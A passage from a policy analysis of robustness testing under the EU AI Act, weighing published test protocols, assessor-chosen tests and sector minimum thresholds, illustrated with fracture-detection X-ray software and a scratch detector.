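A certificate based on the provider's own tests is therefore sound only if its wording covers no more than the tests did. For company A, that wording would be "loses less than 5 points down to 80% of the normal dose".

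### Publishing the test protocol

If company A had to publish its test protocol, the hospital could compare the 80% figure with its own doses. A useful protocol would list the perturbation families, the severities in physical units where possible, the number of independent tests, the threshold with its date, and any earlier attempts. This would be a modest extension of the current rules, because Article 13 already requires the instructions for use to include the level of robustness that the provider tested and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

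The protocol needs separate results as well as a description of the data. The scratch detector, for example, has 80% accuracy on a mix of 80% blue and 20% red parts. From that figure, a factory that makes equal numbers of both can tell only that the detector's accuracy on its parts will be between 50% and 87.5%. With a separate figure for each colour, it could calculate the accuracy exactly.

Publishing the test protocol could show attackers which attacks work, so providers should give those details to assessors and publish only a summary. Publication also does little for people affected by a system they did not choose. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan will never see the protocol, let alone pick a different model. Even if publication reveals that a test is weak, the test remains valid.

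### Independent choice of some tests

An assessor who chooses some of the tests can catch weaknesses that the provider missed or left out. Suppose 20 conditions matter for the X-ray software, among them low dose, movement, plaster casts and metal implants, and company A's model fails in three of them. If the assessor draws four conditions at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 51%

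With eight conditions it rises to 81%. Company A does not know which ones the assessor will draw, so it has a reason to test all 20 beforehand. The assessor could improve these odds by choosing the conditions that look most difficult.

The tests have to stay within the system's intended use, and TÜV Austria's three-part definition would be a good basis for them. Company A could still restrict its domain to normal doses, but it would have to state that limit in its instructions, so the children's hospital would know not to buy the software.

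Independent choice of tests is especially valuable for attacks, because the result depends so much on the attacker's skill. A provider's engineers may try one standard attack for an afternoon and stop when it fails, whereas an outside team has no reason to hope the attack fails. But the outside team needs access to the model and somebody has to pay them, and an assessor whom the provider both selects and pays may also prefer easy tests. For systems that providers assess themselves, authorities could instead test a sample of products already on the market, but that would find problems only after people had used the products.

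The provider's threshold would still apply. If company A permitted a drop of 10 points at any dose, it would still pass with its loss of 6 points at half the normal dose.

### Minimum levels for each sector

Minimum levels could set both the severity of a test and the threshold for passing it. For example, a committee of radiologists, physicists and manufacturers might examine hospital records and require fracture software to lose less than 5 points at half the normal dose. Company A would then fail and company B would pass. Such a minimum would determine whether a product passes, whereas a core list of required tests would only make providers disclose their results. Article 15 offers a starting point because it requires the Commission to work with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for reliable measurement, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

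Hospital records can settle how strong the test perturbations should be, but not how large a drop in detection to allow. A limit of 5 percentage points means accepting that the software will miss up to five more fractures in every hundred. Patients and the doctors who would have to catch those fractures should have a say in that limit.

As with a published list, providers could train for the minimum dose, and company A might sell a model that fails badly at 45% of the normal dose. The committee could reduce this risk by requiring results at several doses, including some below the minimum, and by revising the figures as equipment changes. Revisions would have to be quick to be useful, and CEN and CENELEC have been slow with standards for the AI Act. Keeping the figures in a separate annex would help, because a committee could update them without reopening the whole standard.

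This remedy suits tasks with many similar products and measurable perturbations, such as detecting fractures, finding scratches and recognising faces at border gates. Setting a minimum is much harder for software that judges crime reports, because changing 5% of the words can be harmless in one report and change the whole story in another. For such systems, publication and independent tests are more realistic for now. Publication could begin before December 2027, since it uses results that providers should already have. A minimum for fracture software would have to be ready by August 2028.
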